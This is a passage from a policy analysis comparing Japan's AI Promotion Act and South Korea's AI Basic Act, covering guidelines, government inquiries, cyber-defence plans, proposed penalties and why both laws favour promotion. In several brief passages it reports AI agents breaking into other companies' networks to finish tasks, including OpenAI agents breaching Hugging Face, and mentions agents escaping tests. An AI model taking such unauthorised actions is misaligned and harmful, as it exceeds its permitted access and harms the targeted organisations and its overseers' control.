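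The change on cyberattacks is more important. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, cybersecurity threats were already "materializing" by July, as autonomous AI-enabled attacks discovered unknown vulnerabilities. Both Diet committees had asked the government to consider regulation once a new risk materialised and existing laws and guidelines could not cope. The governing LDP had used the same Japanese word as the committees, *kenzaika*, for AI cyberattacks in its urgent proposal of 19 December 2025. By the summer of 2026, the party and the Cabinet had both more or less accepted that the committees' first condition, a new risk materialising, had been met.

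Neither plan lists loss of human control over AI as a risk. The closest risk listed, in the second plan, is large-scale failure caused by chains of malfunctions, which resembles the Study Group's idea of systemic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's network to complete its task may not be malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, since every component could be working as designed. The plans assign almost every measure to named ministries, so no ministry is clearly in charge of a risk that isn't listed.

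### The Article 13 guidelines

The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025. According to the Government of Japan's minutes, the meeting took ten minutes, and the ministers also approved the draft of the first plan, adopting both texts unchanged. They had presumably settled everything beforehand.

The guidelines cover research and development as well as use, so they address both companies that train models and companies that deploy them. They are voluntary, but One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) warns businesses not to conclude that they can do nothing because there is no hard law. The firm sees these guidelines and the older AI Guidelines for Business, which the ministries updated on 31 March 2026, as together forming the practical code of conduct that the Act lacks.

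A frontier developer looking for specific requests would probably learn more from the business guidelines, which draw on the Hiroshima code for advanced systems. Article 13 also ties the newer guidelines to international norms, so little in them should conflict with the code.

The government encourages compliance mainly by publicising the guidelines. It also has some influence as a customer, because both plans commit it to buying AI "appropriately". By July 2026, 180,000 government employees were taking part in the rollout of its generative AI platform, GENAI. If ministries made following the guidelines a condition of supplying models to GENAI, developers that wanted the contract would have a commercial reason to comply, but one contract may be worth little compared with a frontier developer's worldwide sales.

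### Inquiries under Article 16

The known inquiries are about harm to individuals. The Cabinet Office began the first two before the Headquarters existed and reported on both in September 2025.

| Subject | Trigger | Companies | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Easy creation and a growing number of reported victims | About 50 web apps, not named | None reported | More monitoring and work on countermeasures |
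| AI in hiring and staff appraisal | Wider use of such systems | Several developers and employers, not named | Interviews about their practices | No major problem found; monitoring continues |
| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | X Corp | Immediate improvements | No reply by 16 January; later outcome unclear |

The deepfake study has some bearing on frontier AI, although its subject is far from catastrophic risk. Officials checked about 50 web apps reputed to produce sexual deepfakes and found that only a few still could. The Government of Japan attributes this to cloud providers, which had suspended the apps or told their operators to disable the function because they broke the providers' terms of service. The investigators also found more than 10,000 downloadable image and video generators online, confirmed that some could make sexual deepfakes, and noted that a program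 keeps working once downloaded. A government that wanted to withdraw a dangerous model with published weights would face the same difficulty.

The hiring study relied on what companies told officials. Developers described their fairness measures, and employers said people made the final decisions. The Cabinet Office acknowledged that newer products might have weaker safeguards. This method is adequate for a market overview, but a developer's own description of its safeguards is poor evidence about a model that might help with a cyberattack.

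The Grok case was the first test of the Act against a large foreign company. Users of Grok, the AI service on the social network X, had been altering photographs of real people to sexualise them, and the Cabinet Office asked X Corp for immediate improvements. Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026) reports that on 16 January Onoda Kimi, the minister in charge, said the company had not responded and the government would examine every option, including legal measures. Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, reported that guidance under the AI law might follow if nothing improved. The request therefore seems to have come before any formal guidance, and it is not certain that officials made it under Article 16.

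By then Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had restricted access to Grok (Invezz, *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide*, 2026). Japan's AI Promotion Act does not allow such restrictions, and the next step under it would have been to advise a company that had not yet answered a request.

The public uses of Article 16 suggest that the Cabinet Office first treated it as a tool for visible social problems such as deepfakes, the example in the first plan. Officials could also have investigated a frontier model's dangerous abilities in private, since they would have good reason not to publicize those abilities.

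### The response to cyber-capable models and agents

The government's main answer to models with strong cyber abilities was to improve Japan's defences. The second plan describes a cybersecurity package called Project YATA-Shield, under which officials:

- warn operators of critical infrastructure to strengthen their protection;
- start with leading projects in fields such as finance and extend them to others;
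- use frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in important government systems;
- alert software vendors so that they find and fix flaws early.

This is sensible because attackers and defenders look for the same flaws. If a ministry finds and closes a hole in its network in June, an attacker can't use it in July. This holds whether the attacker is a criminal with a chatbot or an AI agent that has escaped from a test. However, the package doesn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model, and small firms that patch slowly will stay exposed.

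It also gives Japan another reason to stay on good terms with foreign developers. The government needs access to frontier models to run these checks, and the most capable ones come from abroad. The plan calls for closer cooperation with AI developers but warns against depending too much on any one country or company. Officials who rely on a developer's model to protect government networks may hesitate to criticise that developer publicly.

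The Cabinet adopted the plan in the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The plan had described much of this danger, but only as a possibility. It said that an agent could find a weakness, build an attack, carry it out and revise it. Article 16 would have allowed the Cabinet Office to ask OpenAI about the incident, but it is unclear whether the office did so.

### The return of binding duties

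Pressure for stronger rules had begun before the summer. In May 2026 the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published its *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), in which one chapter heading vaguely describes a move from "more or less regulation" to "designing trust". MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* connects the white paper with "responsible" agile governance, a phrase the Cabinet then used in its July plan. Seven members of the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council, a government advisory body, were clearer in June. In *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見*, Ochiai, Nakamuro, Ashizawa and colleagues (2026) wrote that reform for the AI era should include new or stricter rules where the risk warranted them, and better enforcement.

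A Cabinet Office working group reviewing the Act produced a draft at its second meeting, on 11 November. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026), companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance would have to take safety measures. They would report to the government, which could make recommendations and then issue orders, with penalties for companies that disobey.

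A government panel outlined a bill on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), on the news site Nippon.com, describes the bill's duties on providers of advanced AI as a way to prevent cyberattacks. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about 628,000 dollars) and prison terms of up to a year, and would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. That article appeared on a small Pakistani technology site, so its figures need to be checked against the bill. If they are right, the maximum fine would be about thirty times South Korea's, but less than 0.5% of the cost of a 140-million-dollar training run. The threat of prison might matter more to a manager in Tokyo than the fine would to the company.

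The outline restores much of what the Cabinet had removed from the LDP team's draft of February 2024, including inspections and criminal penalties. The main difference is that the working group would have the government choose the companies by their models' performance, whereas the 2024 drafters suggested using a model's scale and purpose.

A performance test addresses the Study Group's doubt about whether size is a good guide to ability. It could also cover a small model distilled from a large one, which South Korea's compute threshold would probably miss. But someone has to measure performance before anyone knows whether the law applies, and the score depends on which test officials choose, how much effort the testers put in and whether the questions were in the model's training data. Japan's safety institute is the obvious body to do this, but it would need more staff and better facilities.

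The government is still considering deregulation. News On Japan's *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI* reported in the same week that the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council was discussing looser rules for AI and self-driving vehicles, with recommendations due around May 2027. The government could loosen some rules and still restrict frontier models, since a rule that keeps a hospital from using a well-tested scanning program does nothing to stop a frontier model from writing malware.

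### Speed and foreign goodwill

The Act's flexibility let the government move quickly. Ministers had guidelines in place six and a half months after promulgation, and they rewrote the national plan as models improved without going back to the Diet. South Korea took longer to prepare its notice on Article 32. Japan also had no threshold to argue about, so officials could have questioned the developer of a model of any size.

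Most of the quick actions, though, were things the government does itself, such as writing plans, warning companies and checking its own networks. When a company had to act, the result depended on what the company chose to do. Cloud providers shut down deepfake apps under their own terms of service. X had not replied to a minister when she spoke to the press. Anthropic voluntarily agreed to share information with the safety institute.

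Defenders of the Act could answer that officials working under a flexible law should try guidance first, learn where it fails and then ask for powers. The working group's draft came less than a year and a half after promulgation, and the government can design it around models that the Study Group had not seen. This approach is reasonable as long as the failures are small enough to learn from, but a serious one could occur before the bill receives Cabinet approval and passes both houses.

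## Why both parliaments put promotion first

The desire for economic growth explains why both laws contain so much promotion, but not why they do so little about catastrophic risk, since a government can subsidise data centres and still require the developer of a very large model to test it. Officials in both countries put their economic aims on record, while the other explanations are mostly inferred from who wrote each law, when they wrote it and who was complaining.

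### Economic catch-up

Japanese officials used statistics to make the economic case. The Cabinet Office's overview of the bill takes its investment figures from Stanford University's AI Index, its usage figures from a survey by the internal affairs ministry, and its public opinion figures from KPMG.

| | United States | China | Britain | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2023 | $67.2bn (1st) | $7.8bn (2nd) | $3.8bn (3rd) | – | $0.7bn (12th) |
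| Individuals using generative AI | 46% | 56% | – | 35% | 9% |
| Companies using generative AI at work | 85% | 84% | – | 73% | 47% |
| People who think current rules make AI safe to use | 30% | 74% | – | 39% | 13% |
| People who think AI needs regulation | 67% | 56% | – | 65% | 77% |

American private investment was 96 times Japan's. But Japan had no general AI law in 2023, so AI regulation can't have caused its 12th-place ranking. The figures are a good argument for spending on research, computing power and training, but they only weakly support leaving out duties on a few very large developers. Officials could have used the last two rows to argue for a stricter law.

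Japanese officials put promotion first before the bill reached the Cabinet. According to the Government of Japan, the outline they gave the Cabinet Legislation Bureau in December 2024 listed four AI principles. The first was to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and make the industry more competitive, and the third was transparency and proper conduct.

On 26 September 2024, President Yoon launched a presidential AI committee and declared that South Korea would become one of the "top three AI powerhouses". According to the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024), he also promised to reform rules such as those on copyright and privacy so they would not obstruct innovation. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, repeated the top-three aim on the day of the Assembly's vote. In the Ministry of Science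 and ICT's press release, he said that the Act would end uncertainty for companies and encourage large investments.

The aim outlasted Yoon's presidency. "Top three" is still the vision in South Korea's national action plan of February 2026. One of the plan's twelve strategic fields is reform of AI regulation, and none is named for safety.

Some lawmakers also had local reasons to promote AI. Jo In-cheol, who had proposed an emergency-stop clause in his own bill, represents a district in Gwangju, a city that wants to be a centre of the AI industry. After the vote he presented the Act as a chance for Gwangju to make a "global leap", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol*.

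If catch-up were the whole explanation, the country further behind should have regulated less. The evidence fits this loosely. South Korea adopted duties where Japan did not, and it came 4th of 36 in another Stanford ranking for 2024, as Charles Mok notes in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law* (2026), though he thought the Act went too far. However, that ranking combines many indicators, including talent and internet infrastructure, so it can't be compared directly with Japan's place for investment. South Korean officials also talked about the AI race with at least as much urgency as Japanese ones. A government in a hurry to catch up had good reason to leave out a frontier duty, yet the compute clause was added in the last months of drafting.

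Some companies wanted regulation for commercial reasons. South Korean industry welcomed the judiciary committee's approval because it ended uncertainty about what the law would require, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'*. On this view, a few mild duties count as promotion because companies can plan around them. This is plausible for the duties on labelling and high-impact AI, which had long been in the bills, but not for Article 32, because the Assembly left the threshold, the methods and the form of the reports to later rules.

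### The ministries in charge

Bodies responsible for growing the industry led the work on both laws. These were MSIT in South Korea and the Cabinet Office's secretariat for promoting science, technology and innovation in Japan. Ichikawa writes that the Cabinet Office relies on short-term transfers of staff, mostly from the economy ministry and the internal affairs ministry, because hardly anyone else in the government has expertise in AI. The outside experts were close to business too. Three of the eight members of the AI Strategy Council ran companies, including Sony's research company and the cloud provider Sakura Internet, according to the membership list in the Cabinet Office's (内閣府) *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024).

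The best evidence for this explanation is that officials had evidently chosen the type of law before the Study Group finished its work. In November 2024, the secretariat sent the Cabinet Legislation Bureau a paper on a bill devoted to promoting AI research and use, as the Government of Japan's copy shows. The group did not discuss its draft conclusions until 26 December. However, officials had heard its earlier discussions and could still have changed course.

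In South Korea, MSIT wrote loose duties, kept the important decisions for itself and resisted an independent regulator, as might be expected of a ministry that promotes an industry. But such a ministry may also want power over that industry. Article 32 requires the world's largest AI developers to report to MSIT, which raises the ministry's standing and places little burden on South Korean companies. The same institutional interest could therefore lead a ministry to support or oppose duties on frontier AI developers.

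Japan's later change of course is a bigger problem for this explanation. The Cabinet Office was still in charge of AI policy in November 2026, when its working group proposed safety duties and penalties, so something other than a change of institution must have changed its advice.

### Harms with victims

By 2024, deepfakes, biased hiring and unfair loan decisions had already harmed people, and campaign groups spoke for the victims, while catastrophic harm from AI was still mostly a forecast. Politicians who respond to complaints will therefore tend to legislate on deepfakes and hiring first. In his September speech, Yoon described fake news and deepfakes as threats to liberal democracy. In Japan, both Diet committees gave deepfake pornography its own clause.

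Developers also found familiar problems when they examined their own work. In the conference presentation *글로벌 AI 규범의 변화와 대응* (2024), Kim Myung-shin, who was in charge of policy at LG AI Research, described the laboratory's 2024 ethics assessments. Problems with data, such as copyright and sensitive information, made up 46% of the risks identified, more than any other category. A laboratory that reviews ordinary research projects this way will find many copyright problems but probably no catastrophic risks.

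A survey published just after the vote, *AGI 안전 및 거버넌스 관행(practice)에 관한 국내외 전문가 인식 비교* (Jeong Seon-hwa, 2024), shows how South Korean specialists saw the larger danger. Jeong questioned 96 of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), including people who develop AI at companies, laboratories and universities, and researchers who study AI law and policy. Jeong works at ETRI, the state-funded laboratory that hosts the AI safety institute, but the report gives Jeong's own views.

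The survey's first three questions were about risk. When asked to choose the greatest threat to humanity's survival from a list of five, 49 respondents picked climate change, 26 nuclear war and 10 AGI, and the rest chose pandemics or an asteroid. On AGI's potential benefits and risks, 47.9% expected more benefit, 28.1% more risk and 24.0% an even balance. The third question asked why AGI might be dangerous and allowed up to three answers. Loss of control was the most common, with 20.7% of the answers, ahead of disinformation with 13.5% and dual use with 11.7%. Bias made up 6.0%.

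South Korean specialists therefore knew about loss of control and took it seriously, even though few ranked AGI as the top threat. Asking them about AGI rather than today's products does invite concern about loss of control. The Act's drafters nevertheless listed ordinary uses such as loans and hiring in detail and did not mention loss of control. Pressure from victims and campaigners, not ignorance among experts, can explain that choice.

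Jeong then asked for views on 50 safety practices that AGI developers might follow. Foreign experts had already rated the same practices in a survey for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). Of the 92 people invited from AGI companies, universities and civil-society groups, 51 replied. The scores below run from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| An AGI developer should | Foreign experts | South Korean experts | Required by the text of Article 32? |
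|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.90 | 1.64 | Yes |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 1.66 | Only as part of identifying risks |
| Commission an outside audit before release | 1.80 | 0.91 | No |
| Report accidents and near misses to government and other developers | 1.72 | 1.29 | No |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 1.61 | 0.98 | No |
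| Register large training runs with the authorities | 1.06 | 0.29 | No |
| Increase the compute and data for the largest models only gradually | 1.16 | −0.17 | No |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than existing ones | 0.64 | −0.69 | No |

The South Korean experts agreed that developers should examine their models, but they were much less keen on outside checks and mostly opposed to slowing development. The largest gap between them and the group abroad was over how companies develop models, where the average was 0.87 in South Korea and 1.51 abroad. The smallest was over internal risk management, where the averages were 1.33 and 1.44.

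Article 32 fits this pattern well. It requires companies to assess and manage risks themselves and omits the practices that would give outsiders more control over development. Lawmakers can't have relied on the survey, which came out on 31 December 2024, five days after the vote, but they could have heard similar opinions from the people they consulted.

Part of the gap between the South Korean and foreign results may come from who answered. The foreign survey sought out leading experts on AGI safety and governance, while many of Jeong's respondents were AI developers. In South Korea, law and policy researchers agreed more on average than developers did (1.23 against 0.83). Abroad, people at AGI companies agreed more than academics did (1.54 against 1.16). Both surveys also asked what companies should do, not what a law should require. Jeong describes a sequence in which companies try out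 practices, the best ones enter guidelines and standards, and legislators then write them into law. Someone who accepts that sequence could give a practice a 2 and still think it too early to legislate.

No comparable survey of Japanese experts is available. Ichikawa argues that the Japanese public worries less about future AGI than Western publics do, and links this to religion and to the friendlier robots of Japanese popular culture. This could explain why almost nobody in Japan called for precautionary rules across the economy. His argument is compatible with KPMG's figure of 77% in favour of regulation, because people can want rules on fraud and deepfakes without fearing AGI. But religion and popular culture change slowly, so they do not easily explain why the government went from a law without penalties to a plan for binding duties in eighteen months.

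The visibility of harm explains that change better. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies and the Japanese Cabinet was describing AI cyberattacks as a present danger. Officials then proposed rules for the most capable models. But visibility doesn't explain why South Korea adopted Article 32 before any such incident, or why the Diet included no binding rule on deepfakes in the AI Promotion Act even though they already had plenty of victims in 2025.

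### American developers and the change in Washington

Most frontier models come from American companies, so a rule on frontier AI can lead to a trade dispute with the United States. Concern about such a dispute may help explain why both parliaments put promotion first. But South Korea's legislators could not have been reacting to President Trump's revocation of the American compute threshold on 20 January 2025, because the science committee approved their compute clause on 26 November 2024 and the Assembly passed it a month later.

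South Korean industry did expect the change in American policy. On 3 December 2024, Kim Myung-shin told a software industry conference to expect Trump to withdraw President Biden's order and relax the rules for American developers. In the same slides, Kim listed a duty based on cumulative compute among the South Korean bill's requirements and noted that the law would apply equally to foreign technology companies. Anyone who wanted to align the bill with the expected American policy still had three weeks to raise the issue before the bill passed, but the compute duty remained in the final text.

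By the time Japan's Diet voted on 28 May 2025, Vice President Vance had criticised European AI regulation at the Paris summit, and Prime Minister Ishiba and Trump had agreed in February to cooperate on AI. Ichikawa notes that the Japanese company SoftBank had also announced two large projects with OpenAI. These events gave Japanese politicians reasons not to add duties for American developers. They can't explain why officials left those duties out in the first place, because the November 2024 paper already described a promotion bill.

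Trade pressure better explains how South Korea treated the Act after passing it. CCIA, which represents American technology companies, asked MSIT in October 2025 to separate the duties of companies that build AI systems from those of companies that add them to their own services. Mok points out that South Korea was negotiating with Washington over tariffs at the time and expected the American government to dislike the law. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*, a notice for American exporters, describes the Act more mildly, as a source of both opportunities and compliance requirements.

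But South Korean companies were asking for leniency as well. At an Assembly hearing on 25 February 2025, industry speakers proposed a grace period of two or three years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. *AI기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (Jeon Soo-bong, 2025), a March paper for a South Korean free-market think tank, gave three foreign developments as background to the debate over the Act: Trump's deregulation, the cheap and capable model from China's DeepSeek, and a shift in some EU countries from regulation towards support for industry. The grace period is hard to attribute to Washington, since domestic companies had requested one within two months of the vote.

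Foreign ownership might also have made a frontier duty easier to pass. If only American companies are likely to reach the threshold, the Assembly can adopt the duty without imposing costs on voters' employers. This is an inference, since no South Korean lawmaker is on record as saying so, and LG could not be sure in 2024 how low the government would set the threshold. Lawmakers in Japan, where the party drafters had excluded start-ups and small models, could have reasoned the same way, but that was not enough to get a frontier duty passed.

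### Legal habit and the wish to be first

Both laws are basic acts, a type of law that leaves details for later. Ichikawa adds that precautionary rules are hard to enact in the Japanese legal system, and that statutes are too rigid to keep up with technology. In South Korea, Yoo described the Act as "not the end but the beginning" and promised decrees and guidelines. The habit of legislating this way explains the vague wording of both laws quite well, but it doesn't determine their content, since the South Korean law still contains safety duties and fines.

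Observers disagree about whether South Korea rushed its AI Basic Act or followed its own legislative tradition. *Korea's New AI Law*, written by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, argues that the act resembles the EU Act only superficially and has more in common with American executive orders that promote AI. South Korea passed the world's first cloud computing act in 2015, and the paper describes a quick, executive-driven way of legislating in which the government can easily amend an experimental law that fails. It also emphasizes that the Korean act combines regulation with industrial policy and relies mostly on oversight after a product is on sale.

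Mok thinks that South Korea caught an "AI safety bug" from hosting the Seoul summit and that its politicians wanted to be at the forefront. He points to earlier digital rules that went wrong, such as a 2009 amendment that required large websites to verify users' real names. Hackers stole many of the resulting records in 2011, and the Constitutional Court struck down the requirement in 2012. He also cites a Startup Alliance survey in which 98% of 101 South Korean AI start-ups had no system for complying with the new law. Startup Alliance's co-head asked, "Why do we have to be the first to do this?"

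The tradition view has better evidence as an account of the whole Act. MSIT dates the first AI bill to July 2020, so the Assembly had been working on the subject for more than four years by the time of the vote. On the day of the vote, the ministry said South Korea was the second in the world to legislate, after the EU. Officials' "world first" claims came later, when the Act was about to take effect, so they are poor evidence of what lawmakers wanted in 2024. Mok's evidence for a summit effect is mainly the order of events.

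But Lee-Makiyama and colleagues don't explain the compute clause. They write that the Act does not single out general-purpose AI, describe Article 32 as a duty on AI businesses in general, and mention the compute threshold only as a detail the government still has to settle. They therefore overlook the provision with the closest foreign precedents. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article from a state research institute, takes a position between the two and sees a mixture of the European emphasis on rights and the American emphasis on industry, with somewhat more weight on promotion.

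The Act's plans, institutions and industrial support came out of long South Korean practice, and the Assembly kept adding to them after the Act passed. Its December 2025 amendment merged nine more bills, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Amendment Passes National Assembly*. The compute clause looks more like a late addition from abroad, and is the part of the Act most likely to have been rushed.

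### Why only South Korea adopted a compute clause

Both countries put promotion first, so their reasons for doing so can't explain why their laws differ on compute. That difference might come from South Korea's role as a summit host, its response to foreign thresholds, or the way its Assembly writes bills. The evidence for each is uneven.

| Possible cause | On record in South Korea | Inference | Was the same true in Japan? |
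|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul summit | Yoon cited the Seoul Declaration's principles of safety, innovation and inclusivity | Hosting made lawmakers want a rule on frontier AI | Largely; Japan led the Hiroshima Process and backed joint testing of frontier models |
| EU and US thresholds | MSIT's release on the day of the vote named both laws as examples of what leading countries were doing | The drafters copied the idea of a compute test | Yes; officials discussed both thresholds in May 2024 |
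| How the bill was written | A committee merged nineteen members' bills | A clause could go in without anyone having to defend it at length | No; there was one Cabinet bill, after months of review by officials and experts |

The summit probably helped in a general way, since it put frontier safety on the government's agenda and gave South Korea a reason to found a safety institute. But Japan had staked at least as much prestige on international AI rules and drew the opposite conclusion about domestic law. Its leaders treated the voluntary Hiroshima code as their contribution. In Ichikawa's view, even the Liberal Democratic Party's 2024 draft had more to do with reputation than with danger, because the party did not want critics to call Japan's laws inadequate when advanced AI caused problems around the world. The drafters themselves gave the more practical reason that without such a law,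 Japan would get too little information from foreign developers.

South Korea would hardly have invented the same measure in the same year without foreign thresholds to draw on. But those thresholds weren't enough to make a country adopt one, since the Japanese officials who studied them decided that a model's size was a doubtful guide to its ability.

The most convincing explanation is the way each bill was written. In Japan, a compute rule needed active support at every stage. Officials had to put it in the bill, the Study Group had to accept it, and the Cabinet Legislation Bureau had to approve its wording. The experts believed that a rule with penalties must be precise, so their doubts about how to measure a model were enough to remove the compute rule. In South Korea, a drafter could write "cumulative compute" and leave the threshold to a decree. The clause then stayed in unless somebody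 objected, and the known objections concerned other parts of the bill.

The Japanese party draft supports this reading. Politicians in Japan also wanted duties for large-model developers, but the idea disappeared once it had to go through the government's own process. If the drafters had been able to insert these duties into a committee alternative, the Diet might have passed something similar to Article 32.

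The legislative route made a compute clause harder to adopt in Japan, but there was also too little demand for one. The LDP had already retreated to "the minimum necessary" law in April 2024, before the Study Group existed, so the experts did not defeat a united party. The opposition had a majority in the House of Representatives in 2025 and could have tried to amend the Cabinet's bill, but it apparently made no serious attempt to add frontier duties. South Korea's clause needed much less demand to survive. The subcommittee's minutes could still overturn this account, for instance if they show a lawmaker arguing for the clause out of concern about loss of control.

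### Arguments for and against promotion first

The best argument for putting promotion first is that a country has to understand a technology before it can regulate it well. In Japan, only 9% of individuals were using generative AI, hardly any officials were specialists, and the safety institute could not run its own evaluations. Investment in research and computing power trains the people a regulator will later need to hire. It may also give the government bargaining power, since a foreign developer has more reason to cooperate with a large customer or a useful research partner.

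Waiting also reduces the risk of regulating the wrong thing. The Study Group doubted in 2024 that a model's size reliably indicated its ability, and smaller models trained with better methods have since strengthened that doubt. Japan can now write a rule based on performance, whereas South Korea would have to amend its Act to cover a dangerous model below the compute threshold. ITIF similarly argues that compute thresholds and labels make companies file more paperwork without making them more accountable, and that they could weaken the industrial measures it admires in the South Korean Act.

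The strongest criticism of putting promotion first is that frontier safety and industrial growth barely compete. A duty on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would not apply to a start-up in Osaka, a hospital in Busan or a carmaker testing AI on its assembly line. Japan could therefore have included such a duty despite ranking 12th in investment, and South Korea did not need to suspend investigations of the world's richest developers to pursue its hope of joining the top three. Promotion also makes safety more important, because a country that puts AI into its power grid, hospitals and ministries has more to lose from a model that can attack them. A government that plans to learn from failures also needs those failures to be small enough to survive.

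The defence is persuasive for most of AI policy, where an early and detailed rule, such as one on hiring software, could burden thousands of companies and turn out to be wrong. It is much weaker for the largest models. Either country could have started by requiring a few developers to notify the government before releasing their most capable models and to hand over their safety test results. This would have placed little burden on them and helped with the lack of knowledge that the defenders describe. Japan's officials would then have had evidence for later rules, even if their first test of which models to cover was imperfect and they had to correct it as they learned more.
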